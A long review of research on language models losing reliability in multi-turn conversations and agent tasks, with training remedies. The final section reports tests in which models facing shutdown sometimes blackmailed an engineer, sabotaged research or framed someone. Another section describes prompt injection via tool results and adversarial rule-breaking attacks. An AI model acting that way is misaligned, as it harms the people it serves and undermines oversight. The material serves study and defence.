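Making the models less random doesn't fix this. Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses each token. Lowering it from 1 to 0 reduced GPT-4o's unreliability from 17.8 to 2.8 on original instructions, but in conversation unreliability stayed at about 30, even when the simulated user's temperature was also 0. Some randomness remains at temperature 0, and a one-word difference in an early reply can change the rest of the conversation.

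Splitting an instruction into just two pieces can make a model much less reliable. In a smaller experiment with 31 instructions, doing so raised GPT-4o's unreliability from 19 to 49, and splitting them into eight pieces raised it to 71.

### Tests of later models

Laban's team later repeated the test on models from GPT-5 onward. The average loss fell from 39% to 33%, and some models lost only 10% to 20% on Python tasks, according to The Decoder's February 2026 report, *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*. The improvement may be smaller than these averages suggest, because the article describes the baseline as the list of pieces in one message, and the original loss against that baseline would have been about 36%.

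Two studies from September 2026 include newer models. In *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) ran five models on the original six tasks. GPT-5.6 Luna lost 13.7 points when the task came in pieces, Grok 4.5 lost 16.4, and the much older GPT-4o lost 19.3. Grok 4.5 had the highest score when the task came in a single message, but GPT-5.6 Luna lost less. The study scored only the final reply, not the best one, so its figures aren't comparable with those of Laban and colleagues.

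*Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation* (Handa and Azad, 2026) tested ten models, including GPT-5.6 Luna, on questions that require facts from several documents. The models received each question in pieces, and a search system fetched documents after every message. Answer quality fell by 11.7% when the search used all of the user's messages so far, by 16.3% when it used only the latest one, and by 17% without any search. Unreliability rose by 47%, less than half the increase in the original experiment. The effect persists in models from 2026, but its size depends heavily on the task.

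### Early answers and guesses

To find out what goes wrong, Laban and colleagues looked at when models first offered a complete answer. In the Python and maths tasks, the average score was 30.9 when the first attempt came in the first fifth of the conversation and 64.4 when it came in the last fifth. Of the 15 models, 14 scored lowest when they answered earliest.

A model that answers early has to guess the missing details. If it is told only that Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, it might assume that he needs 100 and answer 5 hours. When the user then says that Jay wants 60, the model often edits its old solution instead of starting again. Correct programs written over a conversation were 27% longer than those written from one message, which suggests that they contain remnants of earlier guesses. Longer replies were also associated with lower scores in five of the six tasks, perhaps because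 they contain more assumptions.

These are associations, and a model may hold back more often on problems it would handle well anyway. When Laban and colleagues warned GPT-4o that the user might not give all the information at once and told it that it could ask for clarification, its average score rose only from 59.1 to 60.2.

In one test, after a conversation had failed, the user told the model that its answers were wrong, listed all the pieces again and asked for another try. This recap raised GPT-4o's score to 76.6%, but the same list in a fresh conversation gave 90.9%. The model had the same information in both cases, so something in the earlier conversation lowered its score.

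### Replacing the model's own replies

Li and colleagues tested whether the model's own earlier replies make it do worse. They took finished conversations, kept the user's messages the same, replaced every reply except the last with the word "Acknowledged", and had the model write the final answer again.

Over 2,973 conversations, the average score rose only from 55.0 to 57.7. On the pass/fail tasks, the change turned 303 of 595 failures (about half) into successes, but also 195 of 1,329 successes into failures. Scores rose by 22 points on tool calls but fell by 13 on Python functions, perhaps because an early draft of a program can contain useful work, while a wrong tool call has little worth keeping.

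The gain doesn't come from shortening the conversation. In a subset of 264 conversations, the researchers also tried repeating "Acknowledged" until each replacement had as many words as the original reply. The average gain was 6.9 points with the short replacement and 6.8 with the long one.

They then took 237 conversations in which the model had done clearly worse than with a single message, and replaced one reply at a time. After each change, the model rewrote all of its later replies. In 64% of the conversations, at least one replacement improved the result. Of the replies tested, 32% had hurt the result, 11% had helped, and replacing the rest made no difference. Harmful replies were no more common near the end of a conversation than earlier.

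Some of these improvements would have happened without the edit, because a failed conversation can go better on a second try. Li and colleagues checked this with 40 Qwen3-14B conversations, comparing each edited version with an unedited rerun from the same point. The edit added 8.5 points on average, but it made the result worse in 35 of 219 cases.

The five models lost an average of about 19 points when the task came in pieces, and removing all their earlier replies recovered about 3 of them. So the replies affect the outcome, but deleting them all is a poor repair because it removes the helpful ones too. A model would instead have to learn which of its earlier statements still hold.

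### Found in Conversation

*Found in Conversation* (Chen, Wu and Leskovec, 2026) trains a model in two stages to use in conversation the skill it already has on single-message tasks. The first stage teaches it to wait for missing information, and the second teaches it to answer at the end as it would have if the whole task had arrived in one message.

For the first stage, Chen, Wu and Leskovec cut up grade-school maths problems from the GSM8K dataset, leaving out those used in the test. GPT-4o-mini writes the replies that come before the last piece. Early replies say in general terms that information is missing. Later ones may ask for a particular detail, but only if a judge confirms that the detail is missing and necessary. The wording varies so that the model doesn't just memorise a phrase. The final answer nearly always comes from the model being trained, which has solved the same problem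 correctly from a single message. The researchers then train the model on these conversations with SFT.

After this stage, they report, the model tends to hold back too often, even when it has everything it needs. The second stage addresses this with self-distillation, in which a model learns from another copy of itself:

1. The student, which starts as the fine-tuned model, receives the pieces one at a time and writes its own reply to each, up to the last piece.
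2. The teacher, which is the original model, receives all the pieces in one message and writes an answer.
3. A program places the teacher's answer at the end of the student's conversation. For every token of that answer, it calculates the probabilities that the student and the teacher each give to all possible next tokens.
4. Training changes the student's probabilities to bring them closer to the teacher's.

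The quantity to make as small as possible is

loss = (1/n) Σ JS(pₜ, qₜ)

JS(p, q) = ½ KL(p‖m) + ½ KL(q‖m), with m = ½(p + q)

where n is the number of tokens in the answer, and pₜ and qₜ are the teacher's and the student's probabilities at token t. KL(p‖m) is the sum of p × ln(p/m) over all possible tokens, and it grows as p moves away from m. JS, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is zero when the two sets of probabilities are the same and never exceeds ln 2, or about 0.69.

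Suppose the answer to the snowball problem has reached "Jay needs", and only "5" and "3" are plausible next. The teacher gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. The student, which already answered 3 earlier in the conversation, gives each 0.5. The average m is 0.7 and 0.3, and JS is about 0.10. Training lowers JS by making the student more likely to produce "5" after this conversation, which includes the mistaken reply. The student's earlier replies affect its prediction, but this stage doesn't train them directly.

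Ordinary distillation needs a teacher that is better than the student, but even the strongest models do worse when a task arrives in pieces. Here the teacher is the original model, and its only advantage over the student is that it receives the same information in one message. Training adjusts only a small set of added parameters, so the original model remains available as the teacher.

Chen, Wu and Leskovec also tried ordinary distillation from the 8-billion-parameter Llama to the 3-billion one. The smaller model's score in conversation fell from 39.2% to 30.7%.

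### What the training gained

They tested five models on 103 maths problems from Laban and colleagues' benchmark, ten times each. The table gives the percentage solved. "One message" means that all the pieces were listed together in a single message.

| Model | One message, before | One message, after | In pieces, before | In pieces, after | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 3B | 60.2 | 52.6 | 39.2 | 60.4 | 100% |
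| Llama 3.1, 8B | 71.5 | 72.3 | 44.7 | 71.7 | 100% |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 85.0 | 82.6 | 58.9 | 78.7 | 76% |
| OLMo 2, 13B | 82.2 | 77.8 | 54.4 | 77.1 | 82% |
| Phi-4, 14B | 89.4 | 88.0 | 61.2 | 82.4 | 75% |

The gains in conversation are far larger than chance would produce. The smallest model also gained, but it lost 7.6 points on single messages, which Chen, Wu and Leskovec attribute to its limited capacity. After training, it did better in conversation than with one message, perhaps partly because the scoring allows several attempts in a conversation and only one with a single message. The extra attempts also somewhat inflate the "gap closed" figures.

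An experiment with the 8-billion-parameter Llama measured the effect of each training stage. SFT alone raised the model's score in conversation from 44.7% to 55.6%. Adding self-distillation with ready-made replies in the earlier turns raised it to 60.0%. When the student wrote those replies itself, the score reached 71.7%. The largest gain came from training the student on conversations it had produced, as covariate shift would predict.

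Part of the improvement comes from the model answering more often. This Llama model gave no answer after the last piece in 22.2% of conversations before training and 3.3% after. The rate also fell in the other four models, but that can't account for all of their gains. Qwen2.5's rate was only 5.0% before training, and its score still rose by 20 points.

A system prompt that told the models to wait until they had every value was no substitute for training. It helped the two largest models but lowered the 8-billion-parameter Llama's score to 31.3%. Training also cut the number of tokens most of the models used per conversation, by up to 33%, because they no longer wrote long solutions based on guesses.

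### Database queries and tool calls

To test whether the skill carries over, Chen, Wu and Leskovec gave the models trained on maths a short round of SFT on final answers in a new task, using 96 to 201 examples for database queries and 45 to 67 for tool calls. The models got no new examples of how to reply before the last piece arrived.

| Model | Database: original instruction | In pieces, before | In pieces, after | Tool calls: original instruction | In pieces, before | In pieces, after |
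|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 3B | 54.5 | 25.3 | 51.1 | 89.1 | 37.8 | 76.2 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 68.2 | 31.4 | 62.0 | 88.2 | 45.0 | 84.9 |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 81.3 | 39.7 | 70.9 | 95.7 | 42.4 | 85.0 |
| OLMo 2, 13B | 60.0 | 31.5 | 58.3 | 58.2 | 27.9 | 65.5 |
| Phi-4, 14B | 89.9 | 38.5 | 82.2 | 74.5 | 29.9 | 89.0 |

The gains are large, but they combine the effects of the maths training and the new examples, because the "before" scores come from models that had received neither. On tool calls, OLMo and Phi-4 exceeded their original single-message scores because the extra examples taught them the strict format that the test requires. Learning the required format may also explain some of the other gains.

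### Rewarding answers that fit the single message

*Found in Conversation* relies on the model waiting, which doesn't help when the user makes a complete but mistaken request and corrects it later. Chen, Zhang and colleagues also cover this case in *Breaking Contextual Inertia* (March 2026). They had GPT-4o trace the errors in failed conversations to their sources, using only problems that the model usually solved from one message. In over 70% to 90% of cases, depending on the model and setting, GPT-4o traced the error to an earlier reply rather than a new mistake in the last one. That is far more than the replacement experiment by Li and colleagues would suggest, but GPT-4o identified the sources after the fact, without changing any reply to see what would happen.

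Their method applies GRPO to the last reply in a conversation, using only conversations in which the model does worse than it would with a single message. The reward is

R = V + S/G

where V is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and G is the number of attempts in the group. S is the single-turn anchor. To calculate it, the original model reads all the information in one message, and a program takes the average probability (the geometric mean) that this model would give to each token of the reply. A reply that makes sense only in light of an earlier mistake gets a low S. Dividing by G keeps the anchor small enough that a correct reply never falls below the group's average as long as the group contains a wrong one.

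Chen, Zhang and colleagues trained only on maths. The table shows average results across three tests: maths problems given in pieces, Python problems given in pieces, and maths problems in which the user corrects false values one by one. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Before | SFT | DPO | GRPO | GRPO with anchor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 3B | 43.9 | 42.7 | 43.9 | 52.0 | 57.2 |
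| Qwen2.5, 7B | 54.0 | 58.1 | 48.9 | 65.9 | 67.6 |
| Qwen3, 4B | 65.2 | 69.3 | 66.7 | 73.1 | 78.4 |
| Llama 3.2, 3B | 39.8 | 42.1 | 37.5 | 47.3 | 49.8 |

Most of the gain came from ordinary GRPO, and the anchor added between 1.7 and 5.3 points. The anchor may be more useful where no program can check the answer, since in one experiment training with it as the only reward worked about as well as using both rewards.

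Imitation did little to teach the models to accept corrections. On the problems with false values, SFT lowered the scores of three of the four models, and DPO lowered the scores of all four.

Anchored RL and *Found in Conversation* share one test, in which the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 solves maths problems given in pieces by a simulated user who chooses what to reveal. The model began at nearly the same score in both studies, 44.3% and 44.7%. It reached 65.4% with anchored RL and 71.7% with *Found in Conversation*. Chance could account for much of the difference between the two final scores, since the 95% confidence interval for the 71.7% result alone runs from 65.4% to 77.8%.

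### Carrying a short memory instead of the conversation

Luo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Turn Reasoning When Context Arrives in Pieces*, replace the conversation history with a memory of at most 256 tokens, which the model rewrites after each message. On the next turn, the model sees only the question, this memory and the new piece. It writes its final answer from the question and the memory alone. They train the model with RL, rewarding a correct final answer. Every memory update in an attempt gets the same credit, the crude form of credit assignment described earlier.

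In the snowball problem, a good memory after four messages would hold the rate of 20 an hour and the target of 60, but not the premature answer of 3 hours. The model could then calculate the answer from scratch when it learns about the melting.

Luo and colleagues trained two Qwen models on GSM8K problems cut into pieces. When the models worked from memory, the 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy on GSM8K rose from 19.9% to 79.9%, and the 4-billion-parameter model's rose from 37.0% to 87.7%. On harder maths problems that neither had trained on, their scores rose from 33.4% to 55.0% and from 26.0% to 63.8%, respectively. The starting scores were low partly because the length of replies was limited. When the limit was half as long, the larger model scored only 5.0% on the harder problems before training.

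More surprisingly, the memory-trained models still beat models trained on full conversations by 15 to 36 points when they were allowed to read the whole conversation again. The training therefore seems to have taught them to pick out what matters as well as work with short inputs. Training with irrelevant passages also helped. With four such passages between pieces, the 4-billion-parameter model scored 57.0% if its training had included irrelevant text and 43.8% if it hadn't.

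These tests repeat the question at every turn, whereas in Laban and colleagues' tests, the user states the goal only in the first message. Repeating the question makes the task easier, because the model always knows what to look for. Relying on a memory instead of the full conversation also adds a risk, because the model can't go back to the original message if it leaves out a detail or writes it down wrongly.

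### How close is this to an agent's work?

An agent also reads its own earlier messages at every step, so early guesses can mislead it in the same way. An airline agent that assumes a customer is flying alone may search for one seat, quote one fare and keep using that fare after she mentions her two children. The results of the experiments with replaced replies and the benefit of training on self-written conversations probably carry over to agents fairly well.

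The sharded tests are easier than most agent work in one respect. The user states the goal at the start, adds one true fact at a time, and has supplied everything by the last message. Laban and colleagues call this a benign testing ground and expect larger losses with real users. In a small check with 20 problems, Chen, Wu and Leskovec had the user give false values and correct them later. Their trained Llama solved 69.5% of them, compared with 71.0% when the user was reliable. But this user always corrected the mistakes, which a real customer may not do.

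The tests are also short. Most tasks need under 8,000 tokens and a handful of messages, while an agent fixing software may take 80 steps. Even in the tool-call task, the model only has to write the correct calls and never sees results that could change its plan.

The biggest difference is that a model that waits in a sharded test will receive the missing piece in a later message, while an agent often has to get it by searching a database or asking a question the user hadn't thought of. Chen, Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their training leaves out situations where the model has to ask. *Found in Conversation* teaches the model to ask some questions, but the simulated user still reveals every piece even if the model asks nothing.

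An agent also can't always tell that something is missing. The snowball problem looks complete before the user mentions the melting. A model that answers 3 hours at that point has made a reasonable mistake, and in the test it can correct its answer one message later without penalty. But an airline agent that rebooks a customer before hearing everything the customer needs may give up a seat it can't get back.

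## Can training make instructions hold through a long task?

An agent that has every instruction it needs may still stop following some of them during a long task. AgentBench recommended better instruction following partly because agents often replied in an invalid format, a failure that shows up in a single reply. Keeping to a rule over dozens of messages is harder. Training has made models much better at this in simulated chats, but there is less evidence from agent tasks, and following more instructions doesn't always mean completing more tasks.

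### How constraints fade

To measure the decline, Canaverde, Alves and colleagues (2026), in *SEQUOR*, simulated 1,400 conversations of 50 user turns each. They took constraints on form and style from real chats, such as a ban on pronouns. They kept only those that suit most questions, that models don't satisfy by default, and that several judging models assess in the same way. Two hundred invented users then ask everyday questions. The questions are the same in every version of the test, but the constraints arrive in one of five ways:

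- The user gives one constraint at the start.
- The user gives three constraints at the start.
- The user gives one constraint and replaces it every 5 or 10 turns.
- The user gives one constraint and adds another every 5 or 10 turns, up to three.
- The user adds and replaces constraints at random points.

A language model judges every reply. A reply counts as correct only if it satisfies all the constraints in force at that point. The table shows how far accuracy fell from the first turn to the last.

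| Constraints | Average of all models | Best model |
|---|---|---|
| One at the start | 26% | up to 12% |
| Three at the start | 38% | 25% |
| Added over time | 63% | 40% |
| Added and replaced at random | 27% | 9% |

The 63% figure overstates how much instruction following fades, because a reply has to satisfy one constraint at the start of those conversations and three at the end. But the added constraints don't explain the whole decline. Once the third constraint had arrived, the models did worse than they did at the same point in conversations with three constraints from the start. When the user replaced a constraint, accuracy returned to its first-turn level, then fell faster than before. Models can evidently still follow a new instruction late in a long conversation, but they follow older ones less reliably.

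Ten of the eleven models have open weights, and the best performer, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, is a small proprietary model, so the results don't show how the strongest models would do. In a separate check, the judge also rejected about 12% of replies that followed the instructions. This makes the measured accuracies too low but shouldn't by itself cause them to decline.

MultiChallenge, an older test with shorter conversations, has results for stronger models. It measures how well a model follows earlier instructions, uses facts the user mentioned earlier, stays consistent with its own replies, and edits a text over several rounds. *MultiChallenge Update* (Gupta, Siegel and Ayestaran, March 2026) reported a top score of 65.67%, by Gemini 3 Pro. Newer models had improved most at following earlier instructions and using earlier facts. Editing remained the weakest skill, with an average score of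 about 38.5% and a best score of 57.5%.

### Remembering a rule without obeying it

A model might break an old rule because it can no longer find the rule in the conversation. To test this, researchers copy the conversation partway through, ask the model in the copy to restate the rule, and let the original continue without that question.

Kruthof (2026), in *Constraint Adherence Under Iterative Pressure in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation*, gave seven models 38 briefs for research projects, each with five to eight hard constraints and a few forbidden moves. Over six turns, the user asked the model to make its proposal more novel, strengthen the design or add a component. The models could restate the brief almost perfectly throughout, but their final proposals often fell short on at least one constraint. With Claude Opus 4.6 as the judge, the share of conversations that ended this way ranged from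 8% for GPT-5.4 to 93% for Llama-3.3-70B.

These rates depend heavily on the judge. With GPT-5.4 judging, they ranged from 42% to 99%. In about nine tenths of the failures that Claude found, the proposal stretched a constraint without clearly breaking it. Human raters found a clear violation in 7.7% of proposals written in a single message and 36.6% of those written under pressure, so the decline is real but smaller than the highest rates suggest. The models were poor at noticing these failures. When a model's final checklist included a constraint that the judge considered stretched or broken, the model marked it as satisfied in 223 of 229 cases and never as broken.

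Zhu and Yuan (2026), in *When LLMs Forget What They Believe*, gave models one rule per conversation and tested it after 3 to 12 turns. Six of the seven models gave acceptable replies more than 90% of the time. In 70 of the 79 failures (88.6%), the model could still restate the rule. Gemini 3.1 Pro accounted for 47 of the failures, but the share was similar without it (27 of 32). A reply also failed if it obeyed the rule but didn't properly answer the latest question, so some of these cases may not involve a broken rule.

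In both studies the rule was still in the model's input, so access to a rule isn't enough to make a model follow it. The results don't rule out forgetting when an agent has to shorten or summarise its history. Models sometimes break a rule because it is hard to carry out. In a further test at 50 turns, six models always remembered numerical rules but obeyed them only 79% of the time, and all five failures involved counting something within the reply. Competing demands also cause failures, even in short conversations. *Did You Forget What I Asked?* (2026) found that models followed formatting rules 2% to 21% less often when a single message also gave them another task.

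Reminders help some models. Kruthof had the models review the brief twice during the task, which lowered Qwen3-235B's failure rate from 55% to 36% but left Llama's almost unchanged. Zhu and Yuan recovered 62% of the lost compliance by putting the rule in front of the latest message. But when the user had changed a rule, an outdated reminder made the models enforce the old version in 74% of cases. Reminders must therefore accurately reflect which instructions still apply.

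### Adding rules to a coding agent's training

Training a model in one skill can weaken another. Poolside, which develops coding agents, found that reinforcement learning tended to make its models stop obeying the system message, which contains the developer's standing instructions, when earlier training included no explicit examples of instruction following. In over half of the agent tasks, the model then earned no reward because it broke a rule in the system message before any of its code was evaluated (*Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report*, 2026).

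Poolside's remedy was to add rules to the tasks it used for supervised fine-tuning. The steps are as follows, with an invented example:

1. Poolside takes an existing programming task, such as fixing a date error in a calendar program.
2. A language model writes rules that suit the task. The agent must leave the test files alone, use only certain tools, and end with a two-sentence summary. Each task gets several different sets of rules.
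3. A teacher model attempts the task with these rules in its system message. This has to be a new attempt, because an old recording wouldn't show an agent working under the rules.
4. A judging model splits the system message into separate rules and scores the trajectory on each one. An agent that fixes the error and spares the test files but writes a long summary passes two of the three rules and fails the other.

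Poolside checked the judge against human-labelled examples. It also added rules to the bug-fixing tasks of SWE-bench Verified and measured both the pass rate, which is the share of tasks solved, and the follow rate, which measures how well the model followed the rules. It then compared versions of the data that differed in the number of rules, the teacher model and the strictness of the filter. In the end, it used simple templates for the rules and dropped the original system message.

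These experiments improved results on the version of the test with added rules and raised the pass rate, but Poolside gives no figures for either gain. The checks it lists for its final RL stage cover malformed tool calls, stopping too early, time limits and whether the program works, but not the added rules. Keeping the model following the added rules through that stage therefore apparently depends on the fine-tuning examples alone.

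In *Rufus-Air*, Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) at Amazon report results for a different approach, RL aimed directly at instruction following. They trained a 106-billion-parameter model in eight stages. In the instruction-following stage, a language model scored replies against a list of criteria. In the table, IFEval and IFBench test compliance with checkable instructions, and all figures are percentages.

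| Point in training | IFEval | IFBench | MultiChallenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the instruction-following stage | 90.5 | 63.8 | 31.1 |
| After it | 94.5 | 77.8 | 55.8 |
| End of training | 95.4 | 76.9 | 65.8 |

The model went through three stages of agent training and one for general reply quality between the last two rows, and it kept its ability to follow instructions. Poolside's problem is therefore avoidable, at least as far as chat tests can show. The effect of the instruction-following stage on agent tasks is unknown, because the published table of stages has no score from before it. The model solved 74.0% of τ²-bench's retail tasks after that stage and 83.8% after the first agent stage.

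Training on a small amount of good data can make a model better at keeping instructions. In *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (2026), RL on about 900 examples with expert-written criteria raised a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model's score for keeping instructions in MultiChallenge from 23.6% to 45.7%. Its score on a separate test of following the system message rose from 22.5% to 34.9%.

### When instructions conflict

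An agent's instructions can conflict. For example, an airline may require a customer's consent before any change, while a web page the agent reads contains an instruction to book at once. In 2024, OpenAI researchers proposed training models to follow an instruction hierarchy, a fixed order of priority based on who wrote each message. The system message came first, then the user's messages, then the results of tool calls. OpenAI later added a level for the application's developer, between the system message and the user.

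Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, state the rule in terms of sets. Bᵢ is the set of replies still allowed after reading level i, and Cᵢ is the set of replies that satisfy the instructions at that level:

Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if at least one reply is in both sets; otherwise Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁

Suppose the developer requires consent before a booking, the user asks for answers in Spanish, and a tool result contains an instruction to book without asking. The agent first rules out replies that book without consent. Some of the remaining replies are in Spanish, so it keeps only those. None of them follows the tool result's instruction, so the agent ignores that instruction and asks for consent in Spanish.

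Guo and colleagues train this behaviour with deliberately simple tasks, such as keeping a PIN secret or writing in a certain format, and a short program checks each reply. A second model writes messages designed to make the model being trained break the rule. It tests each message on the current version of that model and revises the message, so the attacks get harder as the model improves. Some tasks contain harmless requests that look forbidden, and refusing them counts as a failure. Without these tasks, the model could earn rewards by refusing everything that mentions a password.

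After RL on these tasks, GPT-5-Mini's average score on 16 tests of conflicting instructions rose from 84.1% to 94.1%. Its results in science and mathematics stayed about the same. Its win rate in chat against an older model fell from 71% to 66%, and its score for users' preferences fell from 0.46 to 0.40, so the training made the model slightly worse in ordinary conversations.

Later work adapts the idea to agents, which take instructions from more sources than chatbots do. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) uses five levels: the platform's rules, the developer's system prompt, settings for the individual user, the user's message, and data or tool results. Any two levels can conflict, so the training has to cover ten pairs. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) argues that any fixed set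 of roles is too coarse, because two tool results may deserve different degrees of trust. It assigns a level of authority to each instruction instead of each role.

Which conflicts the training data includes also matters. Chen, Kariyappa and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts*, point out that the training sets from OpenAI and Nvidia lack cases in which two instructions set different goals. For example, a system message might ask the model to translate whatever the user writes, and the user might then ask for a poem. Adding such cases helped two models handle conflicts better in realistic tasks that were not in the training data, even though such conflicts seldom arise in actual use.

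A model can also become less useful to the user as it learns to obey the system message. *HIPO* (2026) scores usefulness to the user and compliance with the system message separately. It trains the model to be as useful as possible while keeping compliance above a required level, and adjusts the weight on compliance during training.

### Keeping track of changes

An agent can't use an order of priority to recognize that a customer has changed her mind, because both of her messages have the same rank. In *When Instructions Change*, Yang (2026) trains models to keep a list of instructions and the current status of each. The method, StateIF, distinguishes several kinds of change, shown here with invented messages from an airline customer.

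| Customer's message | Effect on the list |
|---|---|
| "Show me only non-stop flights." | The instruction comes into force. |
| "Quote prices in dollars now, not euros." | The dollar instruction replaces the euro one. |
| "Include connections, just this once." | The non-stop rule is suspended for one reply, then returns. |
| "You can stop listing the baggage fees." | The user has cancelled the instruction to list them. |
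| "If we go over $500, warn me." | The instruction applies only while the condition holds. |

For the training data, one language model plays a user who keeps changing the instructions over 30 turns, a second updates and checks the list, and a third writes the replies. A program scores five candidate replies per turn:

score = s − 0.2 × (lapsed instructions still followed ÷ lapsed instructions checked)

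where s is the average satisfaction, from 0 to 1, of the instructions in force. A reply that satisfies all of these but still follows one of two lapsed instructions scores 0.9, which is below the required 0.95. The check leaves out lapsed instructions that only forbade something. If the user cancels a ban on the word "I", a reply without that word may be obeying the old ban or may simply have no use for the word.

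Yang first fine-tunes the model on about 12,900 of these turns, teaching it to write the list at the start of its reasoning. Yang then trains it with RL, using one reward for the reply and another for the accuracy of the list. The table shows results for three sizes of Qwen3. The SEQUOR figure is the percentage of turns on which the model satisfies every constraint. The decline is in percentage points over the first 30 turns.

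| Model | SEQUOR, before | SEQUOR, after | Decline, before | Decline, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | 51.3 | 57.4 | 17.5 | 2.5 |
| 8B | 62.6 | 71.1 | 15.9 | 3.0 |
| 32B | 55.8 | 77.3 | 32.5 | 3.0 |

Training almost eliminated the decline. But Yang plots the decline for conversations with three unchanging constraints, so the result shows that the models kept following old instructions, but not whether they could handle changes. The comparison with untrained models also doesn't separate the effect of the list from the effect of practising on conversations full of constraints.

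On MultiChallenge, StateIF raised the 32-billion-parameter model's score from 44.2% to 50.9%, but ImpRIF, a method for complex single requests, reached 57.8% from the same starting model. Yang attributes this difference to what MultiChallenge tests, since none of its four skills involves a cancelled instruction. StateIF has not been tested with tools, so it is not yet known whether an agent can keep such a list accurate through long stretches of tool results.

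### Do agents that follow instructions better complete more tasks?

In some tasks, breaking a rule ends the attempt or leads to the wrong booking, so following the rules raises task success almost by definition. In other tasks, a rule only limits which solutions are allowed, and an agent can follow it perfectly and still fail.

*AdaPlanBench* (Liu, Qian and colleagues, 2026) measured both constraint satisfaction and task success in 307 household tasks, such as getting the wrinkles out of a suit. The agent proposes a plan and learns about a constraint only when it violates one. For instance, there may be no iron in the house, or the user may not want tools that get very hot. Gemini 3.1 Pro's final plan satisfied every constraint in 91% of tasks, but only 35% of its plans were also practical, effective and safe enough to count as successes. GPT-5 satisfied the constraints about as often (90%)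 and succeeded in 68% of tasks.

When Liu and colleagues listed all the known constraints on every turn, the share of plans that satisfied them rose, typically by 5% to 15%, but success rose by less than 3% for three of the four models in this experiment. When they instead gave the models feedback on the quality of failed plans, success rose by about 10%, but the share of plans that satisfied the constraints fell by about 20% for two proprietary models and 40% for two open ones. The models tended to fix the latest complaint and stop meeting earlier requirements.

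Training studies that report both task completion and constraint satisfaction are more encouraging, though they don't isolate instruction following. *Scaling Web Agent Training through Automatic Data Generation and Fine-grained Evaluation* (2026) fine-tuned a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model to use websites. The model completed 25.0% of tasks and satisfied 55.0% of constraints when trained only on fully successful attempts, compared with 28.4% and 58.7% when trained on partly successful attempts. The amount of training data may explain both gains.

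*AgentLTL* (2026) used RL to teach an agent to follow prescribed procedures when calling tools. Compliance rose by 21.3 percentage points and the share of correct answers by 43.8. The trained agent made far fewer tool calls and improved on kinds of procedures that were not in its training. Because the reward covered correct answers as well as compliance, better compliance may account for only part of the gain in accuracy.

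Whether following an instruction helps also depends on the instruction. *From Plan to Action* (2026) examined 21,120 attempts by coding agents to follow a plan the researchers gave them. Agents fixed more bugs with a standard plan than without one, and regular reminders of the plan reduced violations and improved success. Adding steps early in the plan sometimes lowered success, even when the steps were relevant to the task, particularly if they didn't fit how the model normally solved problems.

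## Does agent training preserve safe conduct?

An agent can follow every instruction and still do harm, because some instructions are harmful and some tasks can lead it to break unwritten rules. "Alignment data" also means training examples that address this by teaching a model to refuse dangerous requests, be honest and accept human control. Most of these examples used to be chats, and a model doesn't always apply what it learns from them when it uses tools. Training a model to be a better agent can further weaken this safe behavior.

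A well-trained chatbot declines when a man asks how to find out which flight his former partner is taking. If he instead asks an airline's AI agent to look up her booking, the agent may do it, because the request resembles the many harmless lookups in its training.

### Why chat training fell short

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, ran into this problem with Claude 4 in 2025. Its researchers test for "agentic misalignment" by giving a model a job as an agent in a fictional company, where it discovers, for instance, that the company plans to shut it down. Models from several developers sometimes tried to escape the situation by harmful means, such as blackmailing an engineer.

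In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) considered three explanations for such behaviour: the alignment training accidentally rewarded it, training in other skills produced it as a side effect, or the alignment training had a gap. They now think the gap is largely responsible. The vast majority of Claude 4's alignment data were ordinary chats without tool use. The researchers suggest that in a situation unlike any of those chats, the model fell back on what it had learned from general text, including science fiction in which AIs behave badly.

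Two observations support this. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, which suggests that the training had shaped one character more than the model's general behaviour. Misbehaviour also declined during reinforcement learning, even in a model given none of the new remedies. But that run used only tasks aimed at harmlessness, so reinforcement learning on coding or other skills may still cause damage.

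### Four remedies

The most obvious remedy was to train on examples similar to the test. Kutasov and colleagues had Claude generate tens of thousands of scenarios in which an AI could reach its goal by unethical means, then kept only the attempts in which the AI didn't use those means. Fine-tuning on about 10,000 of these attempts had little effect. The results were much better when the researchers gave the model extra instructions that led it to discuss its ethical reasons in its replies, then removed those instructions before training.

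In the second remedy, the user faces the dilemma instead of the AI. Claude writes a message from someone who could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or avoiding oversight, then drafts a reply. A fresh copy of Claude rewrites the reply to fit the relevant part of Anthropic's constitution, a document that describes how Claude should behave and why. In one example, a security architect for a power grid asks whether automated defences should be allowed to affect more of the network without human approval. Claude declines to pick a threshold, explains why the operations staff and leadership should decide, and suggests ways to speed up approval.

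The table shows how often Claude Sonnet 4 took the harmful action, averaged over three tests involving blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime.

| Training data | Tokens | Harmful actions |
|---|---|---|
| None added | – | 22% |
| Close to the test, good behaviour only | 30 million | 15% |
| Close to the test, with ethical reasoning | About 30 million | 3% |
| The same, with more examples | 85 million | 1% |
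| Advice to users on dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

The advice data matched the best result with about one twenty-eighth of the text. Most of the effect came from the final rewriting step. Without it, the rate was 19%. Leaving out an earlier step that made the users' messages more realistic raised the rate only to 2%, a change within the margin of error.

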